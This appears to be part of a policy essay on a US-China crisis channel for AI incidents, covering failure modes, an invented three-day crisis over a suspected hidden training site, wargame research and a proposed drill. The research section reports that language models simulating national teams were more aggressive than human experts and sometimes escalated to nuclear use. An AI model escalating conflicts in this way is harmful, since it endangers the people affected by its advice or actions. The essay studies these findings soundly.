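A text channel would make the first two problems easier to fix. Freeman and McFarland endorse Christian Ruhl's proposal for a way to acknowledge receipt without formally replying, so that a junior officer can offer some reassurance without committing the government. The top leadership should authorize this in writing, so that nobody can later accuse the officer of overstepping.

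No procedure can make an angry government talk. The two sides could promise to keep sending urgent notices during a dispute, and could keep the AI desks separate from their military and trade talks. Russia kept sending notices of missile launches after it stopped sending New START notifications, so a government may keep sending the messages it values most. But China cancelled maritime safety meetings in 2022 even though they helped protect its own pilots and sailors.

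This record should also affect how Washington interprets Chinese silence about a suspicious project. Chinese officials have stayed silent after accidents, so their failure to answer an inquiry is weaker evidence of a hidden programme than silence from a government that usually replies.

### Other ways the channel can fail

A prompt reply can be false. In October 1962 the Soviet foreign minister told John F. Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, while Soviet crews were installing nuclear missiles there. A false reassurance about a data centre would probably be broad and hard to check, and its details might change when the recipient asked again. The recipient should compare each claim with evidence the sender does not control, such as photographs or customers' records.

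Leaks make officials less frank. During the 2001 crisis, Senator John Warner warned colleagues several times that a briefing on the negotiations was top secret. About ten minutes after returning to his office, Johnson learned that Warner had been discussing the negotiations on the radio. A leak is easy to spot if a newspaper quotes a message, but sometimes the only sign is that replies become vaguer and slower because more senior people insist on approving them. Each desk should record who has seen a message and keep that list short.

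The signs are different when the channel carries too many trivial alerts. Acknowledgements still arrive within minutes, because software or an inattentive officer can send them, but useful answers take longer each month. The two desks could measure the time between an urgent notice and the first action on it, and move more cases to the monthly list if that time grows.

A forged message could do the most damage in a single night. In November 2008, after the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. A wrong message number, or a demand for action before anyone could confirm the message, might reveal a forged AI alert, but an intruder who had studied earlier messages could avoid both mistakes. The recipient should therefore confirm any alarming message through a separate route, such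 as the embassy, before acting on it.

If one side suspends the AI channel over an unrelated dispute, the other may find it difficult to tell at first. If the channel failed in the same way as the defence link, test messages would still get through, but the side that had suspended it would answer every serious question with a promise to check, so daily tests would show only that the equipment worked.

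### Three days in an invented crisis

Suppose the two governments have agreed in writing that either can send an inquiry through the incident channel when it might otherwise act within days. It is a Tuesday in January, 9 am in Washington and 10 pm in Beijing. American analysts report that a new site in Inner Mongolia appears to hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that 11 researchers from one company have published nothing since it opened. An informant says a very large training run will start there on Friday. Some officials want to disable the site's cooling system before then.

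Washington knows how big the site is but not who uses it. The company and a few local officials know who uses it, but the duty officers in Beijing have never heard of the site. The president lets planners prepare the sabotage but forbids them to put any software in the site's systems, because Chinese engineers might find it and conclude that an attack had begun. A second team starts building the case that the site is commercial.

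At noon in Washington, three hours after the analysts' report, the American desk asks who the main user is and whether a person must approve each new training run. The Chinese officer acknowledges the inquiry within ten minutes, so the Americans know only that it has arrived. Beijing can now tell that they are worried, and may suspect that they are choosing a target. Washington does not issue an ultimatum, because Chinese leaders would find it harder to answer one without seeming to give in, and it leaves its forces where they are.

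Ten hours later, at 11 am on Wednesday in Beijing, a holding reply comes, saying that regulators are questioning the company and promising another message within 24 hours. The reply gives no evidence either way about the site, but both sides now have an agreed time for the next message. In Beijing, a security official wants to move the researchers and some of the equipment before the Americans learn more. The deputy refuses, because satellites would see the trucks and Washington would assume the worst.

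If no holding reply had come by Wednesday morning in Washington, the Americans should have repeated the question through their embassy and tried other people. In 2001, when Prueher thought the foreign ministry was not passing on his views accurately, he used two informal contacts close to Jiang. He had met these contacts over tea before the crisis. An ambassador cannot make such contacts once a crisis has started.

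At hour 35, on Thursday morning in Beijing, the Chinese desk sends partial evidence. The company owns the site and uses it for its own cloud business. It supplies customer contracts, with names removed, for 60% of the computing capacity. It also says that it stockpiled chips and stopped all its researchers from publishing because the United States had tightened export controls. The reply does not answer the question about human approval.

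The Americans can check part of this against public records, which show that the company's researchers at other sites stopped publishing in the same month. The two warning signs therefore probably share a cause. In the earlier example, a shared cause reduced the chance of a hidden programme from 42% to 22%. Washington still does not know what the remaining 40% of the capacity is for. Beijing knows or can find out, but it has not learned whether its answer satisfied the Americans.

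At hour 48 the president decides against sabotage. The American desk thanks Beijing for the evidence, names the two missing points and asks for notice before any training run that the company's staff have not approved. The deputies will discuss the rest at a meeting within two weeks. Friday's run may go ahead, which is a risk if the 22% possibility is true. Based on the earlier numbers, waiting is still the better choice, and the analysts can keep watching the site. If the Chinese had sent only a denial, or contracts that turned out to be false, the president's decision would have been much harder.

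### What simulation exercises found

Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues reported in 2024 on four years and 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Players represent governments and AI companies, and choose research and policies as AI becomes more powerful. The facilitators found that AI races made the game world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game.

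These findings are the facilitators' observations, and the sessions did not compare otherwise identical games with and without a hotline. The results also depend heavily on the rules. If the rules give a large advantage to the first team to build a very powerful AI, players have good reason to race, but the game cannot show whether a real country would gain that advantage.

In a more controlled study the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate teams facing the same decisions. The models made many of the same broad choices as the experts but could be more aggressive. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the outcome.

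In another study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Today's models may behave quite differently, but a planner who wants to know how a Chinese deputy would respond to an inquiry should ask people who have worked in that system before relying on a model.

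Exercises with people have limits too. The players don't face the real loss of a career or a city, and an American playing a Chinese official may behave as Americans expect a Chinese official to behave. Exercises are useful for finding practical faults, such as a missing telephone number or a rule that two teams read differently, but they are a poor way to estimate how likely a war is. The two governments would learn most from an exercise in which the officials who will staff the channel play themselves.

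### A drill for both governments

A drill has to go beyond a test call and require a decision that the people on duty would rather avoid. The two governments could run one twice a year, in an agreed week but at an hour that neither desk knows in advance. Every message would carry the word "exercise", and any real alert would end the drill at once.

A small team with members from both countries would write the scenario. It could run as follows:

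1. The American desk sends a notice that an agent has entered a Chinese power company's network. It is 3 am in Beijing.
2. The Chinese president and the responsible minister are both on a plane and out of reach, so the deputy must answer.
3. The Chinese desk sends an inquiry about an American data centre. The company's lawyers tell Washington not to reply.
4. Twenty minor alerts arrive within an hour, together with one forged message that asks an operator to shut down a power station.
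5. The scenario team announces an American arms sale to Taiwan. Each desk must say which messages it would still send and answer.

The next time, the two countries would swap roles. Observers would record how long each desk took to acknowledge a message and to send the first useful fact, whether it caught the forgery, and which questions it could not answer without a minister. Both teams would then compare records and agree on what to change before the next drill. They could publish the date but keep the results private, since a government that feared public embarrassment would probably rehearse its answers.
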